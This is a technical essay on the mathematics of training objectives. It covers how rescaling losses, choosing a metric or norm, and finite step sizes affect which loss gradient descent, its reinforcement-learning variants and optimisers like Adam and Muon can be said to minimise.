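Cardinal utility matters when people choose between gambles. Suppose three prizes have utilities of 10, 6 and 0. A gamble with an even chance of the best or worst prize has an average utility of 5, so the person prefers the middle prize for certain. If the middle prize's utility is 3 instead, the order of the prizes is the same but the person prefers the gamble. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that, under mild conditions, choices between gambles fix utility up to a positive linear transformation. Training losses are also averages, so the sizes of the differences between individual losses matter as well as their order.

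### Averages of rescaled losses

Suppose that in some context the next token is A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the model gives A the probability p. The average cross-entropy is lowest at p = 0.9, and so is its exponential. Taking the exponential for each token before averaging gives 0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p), because a token with probability p has a perplexity of 1/p. This average is lowest at p = 0.75, so the model that minimises it gets the frequencies wrong.

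Rescaling each example's loss with a function g multiplies that example's gradient by g′ evaluated at that loss. Changing the learning rate cannot undo this, because it multiplies the whole step by a single number. If the examples' gradients are linearly independent, the step keeps its direction only when all the factors g′ are equal. For that to hold whatever the losses are, g must be linear.

With minibatches, the problem returns even if we take the exponential after averaging the loss. If each step descends the perplexity of a random batch, the average step gives more weight to batches with a high loss. In the example, the odds of A to B that minimise the expected perplexity of a batch of n independent tokens are 9^(n/(n+1)). So p is 0.75 for single tokens and about 0.88 for batches of ten, which means the function that SGD descends on average depends on the batch size.

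In reinforcement learning for language models, the model attempts questions, a checker marks each answer right or wrong, and training raises the probability p of a right answer. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several algorithms perform gradient ascent on the average, over questions, of an increasing function of p. For the simplest one, REINFORCE, the function is p itself. Rejection sampling trains only on the correct answers it draws, and its function is close to log p. GRPO subtracts a group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives roughly 2 arcsin √p. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the same arcsine function, but notes that actual groups are finite and so give only estimates of the mean and standard deviation in the formula.

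The slope of each function is the weight that the algorithm gives to improving p on a question:

| Algorithm | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, idealised | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Rejection sampling, 8 answers per question | 2 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| Rejection sampling, unlimited answers | 2 | 10 | 100 |

With a single question, these weights amount to a learning-rate schedule, and Davis and Recht call the resulting problems identical. With many questions, the algorithms move in different directions on average, but Davis and Recht still doubt that the choice of function matters much and see no reason to prefer any other function to p itself. A model flexible enough to answer every question correctly maximises all of the functions, just as different classification losses can lead to the same classifier. But a model that cannot answer every question correctly,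 or a run that stops early, has to do worse on some questions to do better on others, and the weights then affect which questions it gets right.

The choice of questions matters in the same way, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) points out for GRPO under the heading "Every sampler is an objective". Drawing a question twice as often doubles its weight in the average step. Drawing each question with a probability inversely proportional to its weight could therefore cancel a rescaling, much as a schedule can when the whole loss is rescaled.

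### Regularisers, noise and large steps

Many training programs add a regulariser λR to the loss L, such as a penalty on large parameters. Replacing L with e^L but leaving λR unchanged alters the balance between the two. If a run on e^L + λR settles where the cross-entropy L is 2 nats, that point is also a stationary point of L plus a penalty about 1/7.4 as strong. Rescaling the whole sum, including the penalty, avoids this problem.

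Gradient noise also makes speed matter. If a rescaling lengthens every step, the run covers the same ground in fewer steps, so the random errors average out less. At the same constant learning rate, runs on f and g(f) will therefore tend to spread differently around the smooth path they share. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (2021) considers noise near a minimum whose variance is proportional to the loss. If time is rescaled to advance at a rate equal to the loss, the motion becomes one on log L, with noise that no longer depends on the loss. The paper takes this as showing that log L is important. But both equations describe the same random paths, so log L is the more convenient description, not the only correct one. Using log L does change the relative heights of barriers. A rise in loss from 0.1 to 0.2 is as high as a rise from 1 to 2 when measured in log L, but only a tenth as high when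 measured in L.

Even without noise, finite steps can make a rescaled loss lead to a different solution. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (Arora, Li and Panigrahi, 2022) compares L with √L. One example is L = (1 + x²)y², which is zero along the x axis. This axis is the floor of a valley that is flattest at x = 0. Gradient flow on L and on √L follows the same path to the same point on the valley floor.

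Gradient descent on L with small enough steps does nearly the same. But on √L the gradient doesn't shrink near the valley floor, so steps with a constant learning rate overshoot. The run jumps from one side of the valley to the other while slowly moving towards the flattest part. Arora and colleagues prove this for a broad class of losses in the limit of small learning rates. Their proof assumes the run gets an occasional tiny random nudge, though their experiments worked without one. A learning rate of 2h√L would give the same steps as a run on L with learning rate h, but this rate shrinks to zero at the valley floor.

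### Optimisers that ignore the scale

Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its length, so every step has length h. The factor g′(f) cancels, so full-batch runs on cross-entropy and perplexity are identical at every learning rate. The factor also cancels for minibatches if the program rescales each batch's loss as a whole, but not if it rescales each example's loss separately.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, seems as though it should behave similarly. For each parameter, it keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Multiplying the loss by a positive constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the constant would cancel exactly if Adam didn't also add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

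Training on perplexity instead of cross-entropy multiplies the gradient by a factor that changes during training. Adam divides one running average by the square root of another, and with the usual settings the numerator's average covers roughly the last 10 steps and the denominator's roughly the last 1,000. Suppose the loss has long been at 3 nats and suddenly drops to 2, while the cross-entropy gradient stays the same size. A hundred steps later, the numerator reflects the new factor of 7.4, but the denominator still mostly reflects the old one of 20.1. Adam's steps on perplexity are then only about 38% as long as on cross-entropy.

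A learning-rate schedule would not always correct this. Updates shrink more for a parameter whose gradients were large before the drop than for one whose gradients became large afterwards, so the direction of the overall update changes as well as its size. When the loss falls slowly, the factor is nearly constant over 1,000 steps and the discrepancy is small.

### Is the objective the whole class?

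Since so much survives a rescaling, we could define a run's objective as an equivalence class containing f and all its increasing transformations, rather than as a single function. This is attractive for full-batch gradient descent, because the loss f with learning rate h and the loss g(f) with learning rate h/g′(f) produce the same steps from every starting point. There seems to be no real difference between them, at least if equivalent descriptions count as one theory.

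The proposal settles whether a full-batch run "really" minimises cross-entropy or perplexity, the sum of the losses or their mean, E or E². *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent* concedes that a "true objective" is not unique, and the proposal makes this less of a problem.

Treating rescaled losses as the same objective doesn't help with rival objectives that have different level sets. For example, no rescaling turns the squared length of E's gradient into E. It also doesn't help an investigator who has only one path and so cannot tell a bowl from a saddle.

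The class is also too broad for much of what people want an objective to explain. For example, the claim that SGD finds good models because it tends toward deep basins or crosses low barriers depends on magnitudes, which the class leaves out. And once the program averages over examples, applying an increasing transformation to each example's loss generally changes the direction of training. For ordinary minibatch SGD, only positive linear transformations of each example's loss are always harmless, provided the learning rate is adjusted to match. By that standard, cross-entropy and twice cross-entropy are still the same objective, but REINFORCE and GRPO have different objectives when trained on many questions.

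## Can a different measure of distance make up for a different loss?

The claims about steepest descent so far have assumed Euclidean distance in parameter space, but which direction is steepest depends on the measure of distance. If we can choose that measure freely, a training process is steepest descent on nearly every function that decreases along all its paths.

### Why "steepest" needs a metric

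A loss gives every parameter setting a height, but it doesn't determine how far apart two settings are. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a mountaineer who plans a route by drawing a line that crosses a map's contour lines at right angles. On an accurate map, this is the steepest route. On a sheared map, the same method gives a different route, because shearing changes the angles. The mountaineer can check a map against distances on the ground, but it is unclear what distances between a network's parameter settings could be checked against.

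A metric is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. At each point it consists of a symmetric matrix G, and a small step d has squared length dᵀGd, which must be positive unless d is zero. The steepest direction is the one in which f falls most over a step of a fixed small length. In that direction, Gd is proportional to minus the list of partial derivatives of f, so the gradient of f under the metric is

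G⁻¹ × (partial derivatives of f).

If G is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary gradient. Because G is symmetric, a metric on n parameters consists of n(n + 1)/2 functions of those parameters, which means three functions for two parameters and about 5 × 10¹⁷ for a billion.

Even a change of units changes the metric. Suppose a programmer stores v = 2y instead of y. The loss E = ½(x² + 4y²) becomes ½(x² + v²), and Euclidean gradient flow in x and v moves in a straight line to the origin, whereas the flow in x and y followed the curve y = x⁴. In terms of x and y, the new run is still steepest descent on E, but under the diagonal metric with entries 1 and 4, which makes a step in y count as twice as long.

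Other changes of variable give metrics that vary from place to place. Let x = u², and suppose the program runs Euclidean gradient flow on a loss f(x) by adjusting u. Then u changes at the rate −2u f′(x), so x changes at the rate −4x f′(x). This is steepest descent on f in x under the metric 1/(4x), which makes a given change in x longer when x is small. Surace and colleagues work through the case f = (x − 1)², starting from x = 2. Descent in x gives x = 1 + e^(−2t), while descent in √x gives x = 1/(1 − ½e^(−8t)). At t = 0.1, x is 1.82 in the first case and 1.29 in the second.

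The second motion also has a potential under Euclidean distance in x, which is (8/3)x³ − 4x². With several parameters, there is usually no such potential. If each xᵢ is the square of a stored number uᵢ, the velocity of xᵢ is −4xᵢ times the partial derivative of f with respect to xᵢ, and in general these velocities are not the negative Euclidean gradient of any function of the x's. So whether a motion has a potential can depend on the choice of distance.

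### One motion, two losses

The vector field (−x, −4y) identifies E only if distance is Euclidean. Under other metrics, it fits other losses equally well. The function ½(x² + y²) has partial derivatives (x, y), and under the diagonal metric with entries 1 and ¼ its gradient is (x, 4y), the same as the Euclidean gradient of E. Gradient descent therefore takes the same steps on both losses, from every starting point and at every learning rate. The same is true of ½(ax² + by²) for any positive a and b, if the diagonal metric has entries a and b/4.

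A varying metric can even reverse which of two minima is deeper. Consider the one-parameter loss

f(x) = x⁶/6 + x⁵/5 − x³/3 − x²/2.

Its derivative is (x³ − x)(x² + x + 1), and the second factor is always positive, so f has minima at −1 and 1 and a barrier between them at 0. The barrier has height 0, the left-hand minimum is at −1/5 and the right-hand minimum at −7/15. The mirror image f(−x) has the derivative (x³ − x)(x² − x + 1) and has its deeper minimum on the left. Under the metric

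G(x) = (x² − x + 1)/(x² + x + 1),

steepest descent on the mirror image has exactly the velocity of Euclidean descent on f. G never leaves the range from ⅓ to 3, so the change of distance is mild. An investigator could watch this process from every starting point and still not know which basin is deeper. Separate basins already caused trouble when only the direction of descent was known, but here the speeds agree as well.

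### A metric for any loss that falls

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, give a recipe for these metrics. Let g be an update, as a vector, and let p be minus the ordinary gradient of the loss. Suppose that p · g is positive, which means that the update makes an acute angle with the Euclidean downhill direction and that the loss falls if the step is small enough. They look for a symmetric matrix M, positive in every direction, with Mg = p. Such a matrix is a metric under which g is exactly the downhill gradient. It has two parts:

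1. The matrix ppᵀ/(p · g) turns g into p. On its own it isn't a metric, because it gives zero length to any step at right angles to p.
2. The second part is any symmetric matrix that sends g to zero and is positive on all directions at right angles to g. Adding it leaves Mg = p unchanged.

A step could have zero length under the sum only if it were both parallel to g and at right angles to p, which is impossible because p · g > 0. Shoji and colleagues also prove that every suitable metric has this form. With n parameters, the second part contains n(n − 1)/2 free numbers, so most of the metric is undetermined even when the update and the loss are known.

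In the running example at (1, 1), the update direction is g = (−1, −4). The loss ½(x² + y²) gives p = (−1, −1), so p · g = 5 and the first part is the 2×2 matrix whose entries are all 0.2. The direction (4, −1) is at right angles to g. Adding 0.05 times its outer product with itself gives a matrix with 1 and ¼ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which is the metric found above. A different positive multiple gives another metric that works equally well at that point.

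Some of these metrics distort ordinary distance more than others. The condition number of M is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, or equivalently the ratio of the squared lengths that it assigns to a Euclidean unit step in its longest and shortest directions. A value of 1 means that M only changes the scale. If ψ is the angle between g and p, the smallest condition number that any suitable metric can have is

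(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|).

This measures strain, meaning how far the metric must depart from the Euclidean one for the update to be steepest descent on the chosen loss. The strain is 1 when the update points straight downhill, 3 when it is 30° away from that direction, about 14 at 60° and about 13,000 at 89°. At 90° no metric works. For the loss ½(x² + y²) and the update field (−x, −4y), the strain is about 3.1 at (1, 1) and never exceeds 4.

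An unrelated loss will usually have a huge strain. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√n, so the formula gives a strain of about 4n. About half of all directions make an acute angle with any given update and are therefore formally eligible, but with a billion parameters the metric would typically have to stretch some squared lengths about 4 billion times as much as others.

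Shoji and colleagues apply the recipe to feedback alignment, a learning rule proposed as more plausible for brains than the usual method. The usual method finds the gradient by sending error signals backwards through the same weights that carried the signals forwards. Feedback alignment sends the errors through fixed random weights instead, so its updates generally don't follow the gradient. The researchers trained a small linear network this way on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and plotted the eigenvalues of the least strained metric over the course of training. Performance improved, although the loss did not fall at every moment.

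The test shows that one can compute such a metric, but it couldn't have counted against the theory, because the algebra guarantees a metric wherever the update makes an acute angle with the downhill direction. Where the loss rises, the paper replaces it with its average over a window of time, which falls as long as the loss is lower at the end of the window than at the start. The rule then descends this average, which depends on where the rule is about to take the parameters. For discrete steps, the proof also needs a small learning rate unless the loss is convex. The paper conjectures that every sequence of updates with an overall improvement is steepest descent on some loss under some metric, but doesn't prove it.

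In their other experiment, Shoji and colleagues took a stable linear system that isn't Euclidean descent on any function, and constructed a quadratic function that decreases along all its paths. The construction requires a choice of symmetric positive matrix, and they used the identity. Any other such matrix gives another decreasing function with its own metric, and nothing in the motion favours the identity. They conclude that their results support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. But a rule that lowers one loss usually lowers many others, so we can't tell from their results which loss to take the gradient of.

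### From single updates to whole systems

The recipe treats each update separately. Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012), in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function*, prove the corresponding result for a whole vector field. A strict Lyapunov function is one that falls at a non-zero rate wherever the system is moving. If a continuous vector field has such a function, they show that the motion is steepest descent on it under some metric that varies continuously wherever the field isn't zero.

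Their metric makes the motion perpendicular to the level sets. Bárta's *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* gives the construction in detail and extends it to systems with infinitely many dimensions. At each point, the construction splits any step into a part along the motion and a part along the level set. It treats the two parts as perpendicular and sets the squared length of the velocity equal to the rate at which the function falls. Any metric can be used for lengths within the level set.

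The theorem weakens a distinction between senses of "descends". Under Euclidean distance, ½(x² + y²) meets only the decrease condition for the flow on E. But if the metric can be chosen freely, any function that decreases everywhere at a non-zero rate also meets the right-angle and velocity conditions away from the resting points. Saying that a process descends f as steeply as possible then adds little to saying that f decreases.

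How much of a motion counts as downhill depends on the metric. McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux's earlier paper *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems* writes any system with a Lyapunov function as a matrix, not necessarily symmetric, times the function's ordinary gradient. One choice of matrix amounts to splitting the velocity into a Euclidean downhill part and a sideways part along the level set. At (1, 1), the velocity (−1, −4) splits into (−2.5, −2.5), which heads straight down ½(x² + y²), and (1.5, −1.5), which keeps it constant. Under the metric with 1 and ¼ on its diagonal, the same velocity has no sideways part. So the same training run can be described as descent plus drift or as pure descent.

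Bárta gives an example from physics that contains the running example. When heat spreads through a rod whose ends are kept cold, each wave-like component of the temperature decays at a rate proportional to the square of its frequency n. The first two components shrink like x and y in the field (−x, −4y). Under the standard distance, the spread of heat is steepest descent on ½∑n²u(n)², which measures how uneven the temperature is. It is also steepest descent on ½∑u(n)², the total squared temperature, if component n has weight 1/n² in the squared distance. With only the first two terms, the two losses are E and ½(x² + y²).

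### What happens at the resting points

The 2012 theorem excludes the points where the motion stops, where the choice of metric is more limited. The function ½(x² + xy + y²) falls along every path of the field (−x, −4y), so it is a strict Lyapunov function. A metric that makes the motion steepest descent on this function must have an off-diagonal entry of ½ on the x axis and ⅛ on the y axis. These values hold arbitrarily close to the origin, where the axes meet, so no metric that is continuous there can make the motion steepest descent. For this field, the two values agree for a quadratic function only if it has no xy term.

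Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, turn this into an exact test. Suppose f has a single critical point, which is its minimum. Under mild assumptions, a field is minus the gradient of f under some smooth metric if and only if the motion stops at the minimum, f falls at a non-zero rate everywhere else, and the linear approximation to the motion at the minimum satisfies a symmetry condition involving the second derivatives of f. In the running example, the symmetry condition excludes the xy term near the origin but leaves the curvatures along the two axes free.

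If the motion spirals into a resting point, no function with continuous second derivatives passes the test. In Bárta's example, x has velocity −y and y has velocity 2x − 2y. The function 2x² + y² − xy falls along all the system's paths, so everywhere except at the origin there is a metric that makes the motion steepest descent on this function. But no metric that is continuous at the origin can produce a spiral there. Because a metric is symmetric, the linear approximation would have to stretch or shrink along fixed directions, and a spiral has no such directions.

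This matters for optimisers with momentum, which carry over part of each step to the next. With small steps, such an optimiser moves like a particle rolling with friction, and if the friction is low it oscillates around a minimum. As the oscillation dies away, the parameters and velocities together trace a spiral. Near that minimum, the optimiser is therefore not following the steepest descent of any smooth function of the parameters and velocities, under any continuous metric.

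The test also excludes a natural candidate for the objective of some Markov chains, which are systems that jump at random between states at fixed rates. The candidate is the relative entropy between the current probabilities and the long-run ones, which always falls if every state can eventually lead to every other. As Brooks and Maas recount, Dietert proved that relative entropy can be the potential under a smooth metric only if the chain is reversible, which means that in the long run each jump is as frequent as its reverse. A chain that cycles through three states in one direction fails because its probabilities spiral towards one third each. Dietert (2014), in *Characterisation of gradient flows on finite state Markov chains*, also proves that whenever the matrix of rates has a full set of real eigenvectors, some smooth function and some metric fit, though the function may not be relative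 entropy.

The test is less helpful for neural networks. It assumes that the loss curves in every direction at its minimum, but many networks have valleys of equally good settings, and training often stops before it reaches a resting point. Bárta shows that at a flat resting point the answer depends on the function chosen, and that sometimes no function works.

Some facts about the objective hold under any continuous metric. The objective must fall whenever the process moves, so a path that loops back to an earlier point cannot be descent under any metric. At resting points where the matrix of second derivatives is invertible, a minimum of one candidate objective cannot be a saddle of another, because the metric multiplies that matrix by a positive definite one, which doesn't change how many directions are unstable.

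### Optimisers as choices of norm

Researchers who design optimisers deliberately choose the measure of distance that defines "steepest", and they also use norms, which are more general than metrics. A norm is any rule for the size of a step that scales with the step and satisfies the triangle inequality. The steps of size 1 form an ellipsoid under a metric, but under a norm they can also form a cube. The steepest step of size 1 is still the one that lowers the loss most to first order.

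At (1, 1), where the gradient of E is (1, 4), the best step is in the direction (−1, −4) if size means Euclidean length. If size means the largest change to any one parameter, the best step of size 1 is (−1, −1), since both parameters can change by 1 without making the step larger. If size means the sum of the absolute changes, the best step of size 1 is (0, −1), which changes only the parameter with the largest partial derivative. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) uses these three norms to recover gradient descent, sign descent and coordinate descent from a single definition.

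Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, apply this idea to optimisers that people had justified in other ways. As *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) explains, their interpretation requires switching off the optimisers' running averages. Without averaging, Adam divides each partial derivative by its own size, which leaves only the sign. Shampoo treats a layer's weights as a matrix and multiplies the gradient on both sides by matrices built from past gradients. Without averaging, it keeps the gradient's singular vectors and sets all its non-zero singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its main directions) to 1. This is the steepest step under the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Muon, a more recent optimiser, is designed to take the same step more directly.

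Suppose the gradient for a layer is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its singular values are 3 and 1.

| How the norm measures a step | Steepest step, up to sign and scale | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of all entries | rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) | Gradient descent |
| Largest entry | rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) | Sign descent; Adam without averages |
| Largest stretching factor | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Muon; Shampoo without averages |

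*Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) traces the spectral version back to work on restricted Boltzmann machines in 2015, well before Muon. The classification is only approximate for optimisers used in practice. *Mousse* (2026) describes Adam's norm as roughly a weighted version of the largest-entry norm. Muon uses a few rounds of a polynomial formula instead of computing the singular values. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) studies how the number of rounds, the choice of polynomial and a small stabilising constant determine what kind of classifier Muon approaches in the long run, including the case in its title, where Muon loses its spectral bias.

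Even if we agree on one of these norms, the path doesn't identify the loss. Sign descent with steps of 0.2 goes from (1, 1) to (0.8, 0.8) on both E and ½(x² + y²), because their partial derivatives have the same signs everywhere. No rescaling turns one function into the other. Similarly, any gradient that is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues gives the same steepest direction under the spectral norm as the gradient in the table. These optimisers discard much of the gradient's direction as well as its length, whereas normalised Euclidean descent discards only the length.

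Performance does not single out a norm either. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) favours the spectral norm because it gives the tightest bound on how much a weight matrix can amplify its input. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) argues that for many matrices the right norm should not depend on the choice of perpendicular axes for inputs and outputs. This requirement excludes the largest-entry norm but permits both the spectral norm and Euclidean length, so it doesn't decide between Muon and gradient descent. One run may also combine several norms. *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* (2026) gives the example of using the spectral norm for large attention matrices, the largest-entry norm for embeddings (the layers that turn tokens into vectors) and Euclidean length for small dense layers.

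*Muon is Not That Special* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against a special geometry. It introduces a family of optimisers that includes gradient descent and Muon. For GPT-2, an early language model, the best members of the family corresponded to "quasi-norms", which violate the triangle inequality. The paper also introduces Kaon, an optimiser that replaces the singular values of the gradient with random noise, and reports that it performs as well as Muon. It attributes performance to how well the step lines up with the gradient and whether the step size suits the loss at that point. *Which Geometry on Which Layer?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that neither the sign norm nor the spectral norm by itself implies an advantage when small batches make the gradient noisy. These results concern how fast models train, but they weaken the argument that an optimiser works because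 it uses the true measure of distance.

### Is any metric privileged?

If one metric were correct for training, choosing it would remove the trade-off between distance and loss. The obvious candidate is Euclidean distance in the coordinates that the code uses. For gradient descent, this metric recovers the nominal loss. Under it, a change from y to 2y correctly counts as real, because the change leads to a different run. But identifying those coordinates requires the code, and an investigator who has the code can already read the loss from it.

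Insisting on Euclidean distance also gives strange answers for other optimisers. Sign descent on E has velocity −1 or 1 in each parameter, which under Euclidean distance is steepest descent on |x| + |y|. On this view the program minimises |x| + |y|, although its code computes the gradient of E. For a loss whose valley runs diagonally, such as x² + xy + y², sign descent isn't Euclidean descent on any continuous function. The intentions of the optimiser's designers may not settle which measure is right. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) reports that Bernstein and Newhouse regard ordinary gradient descent as a "type error", because it subtracts a list of slopes from a list of positions without first using a norm to convert one into the other. On their view, the people who wrote the standard code weren't choosing a geometry.

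#### The Fisher metric

If a model outputs probabilities, we can measure the distance between two parameter settings by how different their predictions are. The Fisher metric does this for small changes. Its matrix averages the products of the partial derivatives of the log-probability, using the model's own predictions as weights. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, the metric is 1/(p(1 − p)), so moving p from 0.01 to 0.02 is about four times as far as moving it from 0.50 to 0.51. Because the distance is between predictions, it is the same however we parameterise the model. Steepest descent under this metric is called natural gradient descent.

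According to Chentsov's theorem, the Fisher metric is the only metric, up to a constant factor, whose distances stay the same when a sufficient statistic replaces the data. A sufficient statistic is a summary that loses no information about which distribution produced the data. For example, the number of heads is sufficient for a series of tosses of one coin. Nielsen (2020), in *An Elementary Introduction to Information Geometry*, also describes the Fisher metric as the unique invariant metric up to scale.

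However, the theorem is about distances between probability distributions, and a training program needn't use them. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and predicts outcome A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), while A actually occurs with frequency q. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to θ is p − q, so Euclidean gradient flow in θ changes p at the rate p(1 − p)(q − p). Steepest descent on a function f under the Fisher metric changes p at the rate −p(1 − p)f′(p). These rates are equal if f(p) = ½(p − q)². So if Fisher distance is the correct one, this ordinary run on cross-entropy is minimising squared error.

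Both functions are lowest at p = q, but they penalise mistakes very differently. As p approaches zero, the cross-entropy grows without limit, while the squared error never exceeds ½. A defender of the Fisher metric could accept this result and say that the run has an unexpected objective. The alternative is to describe the same motion of p as descending cross-entropy along a route that isn't the steepest.

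In a neural network, the Fisher matrix often isn't strictly a metric on the parameters. If two weights affect the output only through their product, doubling one and halving the other changes no prediction, so the distance between the two settings is zero. Adding a small constant to the matrix avoids this but reintroduces an arbitrary choice. Another option is to measure distances between predictions, but that no longer gives a metric on the parameters. Surace and colleagues, discussing the brain, see no clear reason why natural selection would favour a metric for its mathematical properties. They also mention that the Wasserstein metric, another popular distance between distributions, has attractive properties of its own.

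#### Physical cost and least strain

Surace and colleagues would rather base the metric on the resources needed to change each parameter. A synapse releases its chemical signal with a certain probability, and raising that probability from 0.9 to 1.0 may use more energy than raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. If experimenters could measure these resources independently, researchers could no longer remove every misfit by adjusting the metric. Surace and colleagues note that existing data on synapses are consistent with a Euclidean metric, after suitable normalisation, but probably can't exclude one based on energy use.

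The work a computer does to update weights gives little basis for a measure of distance. Writing a new value for a weight takes the same operations whether the value changes by 0.001 or by 1, so the work doesn't grow with the size of the change. Counting the weights that changed would penalise updates to many weights, but the count wouldn't be a metric, since halving every change would leave it the same.

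The remaining option is to choose the loss that requires the least strain. This is partly appealing because it would rank an unrelated function with a strain in the billions far below one with a strain of 4, and it gives a number even when no loss fits perfectly. But the condition number compares a metric with Euclidean distance, so this rule already assumes Euclidean distance. If we describe the field (−x, −4y) using v = 2y, it becomes (−x, −4v), and the loss with the least possible strain is ½(x² + 4v²). In the original coordinates that is ½(x² + 16y²), not E. Changing the units therefore changes which loss the rule selects, even though the motion is the same.

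Strain also does not measure how the scale varies from place to place. Metrics that preserve Euclidean angles and change only the scale, which Nielsen calls conformal, have a condition number of 1 everywhere. With a single parameter, every metric is conformal, so the double well and its mirror image both have the minimum strain of 1, even though a different minimum is deeper in each. A penalty for changes of scale would favour f with a constant metric over its mirror image with a varying one. But if the programmer had stored a different function of x, with the metric G constant in the new coordinate, the same penalty would favour the mirror image.

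## Which loss does gradient descent follow when its steps are finite?

Even if we accept Euclidean distance in the coordinates that the code uses, we can still doubt which loss gradient descent follows, because its finite steps leave the path of gradient flow on E. We could say that the steps follow E badly, or we could look for a different smooth motion that they follow well, as backward error analysis does in numerical analysis. Barrett and Dherin applied this method to gradient descent and found that, to a first approximation, the motion is gradient flow on a modified loss, which is E plus a small multiple of the squared length of E's gradient.

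### Deriving the correction

Here θ denotes the parameters, ∇E the gradient of E, and H the matrix of E's second derivatives. The derivation assumes that the unknown motion has velocity −∇E + h f₁, where f₁ is a vector field still to be found. It then compares where this motion is after time h with where one gradient descent step ends.

1. A motion that starts at θ with velocity v and acceleration a reaches θ + hv + ½h²a after time h, up to an error of order h³.
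2. To leading order, the velocity is −∇E. Moving at that velocity changes ∇E at the rate −H∇E, so the acceleration is H∇E.
3. The motion therefore reaches θ − h∇E + h²(f₁ + ½H∇E), up to order h³.
4. A step of gradient descent reaches θ − h∇E, with no h² term. The two agree up to order h³ if f₁ = −½H∇E.
5. The gradient of |∇E|² is 2H∇E, so f₁ is −¼ times the gradient of |∇E|².

The velocity is then minus the gradient of

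E + (h/4)|∇E|²,

which is the modified loss. The reason for the correction is easy to see in a bowl. The flow slows down as the ground flattens, whereas a discrete step uses the initial gradient throughout and so goes further. The modified flow makes up the difference by moving faster.

In the running example, |∇E|² is x² + 16y², so with h = 0.2 the modified loss is 0.55x² + 2.8y². The table shows the factor by which each motion multiplies a coordinate in time h.

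| Motion | x, h = 0.2 | y, h = 0.2 | y, h = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of gradient descent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Flow on E | 0.819 | 0.449 | 0.9231 |
| Flow on the modified loss | 0.803 | 0.326 | 0.9202 |

The error after one step is of order h² for the flow on E and h³ for the flow on the modified loss. Dividing h by ten should therefore divide the errors by about 100 and 1,000. The errors in y shrink by factors of about 80 and 750. Over a fixed training time, the number of steps is proportional to 1/h, so the accumulated errors are of order h and h².

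These orders describe what happens as h shrinks, not whether a particular learning rate is small enough. Barrett and Dherin give a formula for a safe range, but it is generally difficult to work out where the first correction alone is adequate, and they rely on experiments to argue that the range overlaps with the learning rates people use. The correction is not small at the edge of stability, where a direction with curvature 2/h on E has twice that curvature on the modified loss.

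### Implicit steps reverse the sign

The implicit Euler method evaluates the gradient at the point where the step ends:

new parameters = old parameters − h × gradient of E at the new parameters.

The program has to solve an equation to find that point. To first order, the gradient there is ∇E − hH∇E, so the step reaches θ − h∇E + h²H∇E. The flow on E has only half as large an h² term, so f₁ must now be +½H∇E, and the modified loss is

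E − (h/4)|∇E|².

In the example, an implicit step with h = 0.2 multiplies x by 0.833 and y by 0.556, so it shrinks both coordinates less than the flow on E does. The modified flow multiplies them by 0.835 and 0.619, which is closer to the implicit step in both coordinates than the flow on E is. If the program instead averages the gradients at the two ends of the step, the corrections cancel at this order.

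A programmer can therefore turn a penalty on steep regions into a reward for them without changing the loss. The correction depends on the algorithm, the loss and the measure of distance. Halmos and Hanin (2025), in *Implicit Bias of the JKO Scheme*, prove that both formulas hold on curved spaces, provided that the space's metric defines the gradient and its length.

Their main result concerns the JKO scheme, which moves a whole probability distribution in implicit steps. Each step chooses the distribution that minimises an energy plus a penalty on its Wasserstein distance from the current distribution, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other. They find the same minus sign, with the squared slope of the energy in place of |∇E|².

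If the energy is negative entropy, the continuous flow is heat diffusion, which widens a bell curve with standard deviation 1 to 1.0954 in time 0.1. One JKO step of that size widens it to only 1.0916, close to the modified flow's 1.0913. So the reversal also occurs for probability distributions, not only for finite lists of parameters.

### What minibatches add

Each step of SGD uses the gradient of a different function, so the derivation above doesn't apply directly. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, deal with this by analysing a whole epoch, which is one pass through the data. They divide the examples into m fixed batches, with losses E₁ to Eₘ whose average is E. After one epoch, SGD reaches

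θ − mh∇E + h² × (the sum of Hⱼ∇Eₖ over pairs where batch k comes before batch j),

up to an error of order m³h³. The h² term arises because the step on batch k changes the point at which the program evaluates the gradient of batch j.

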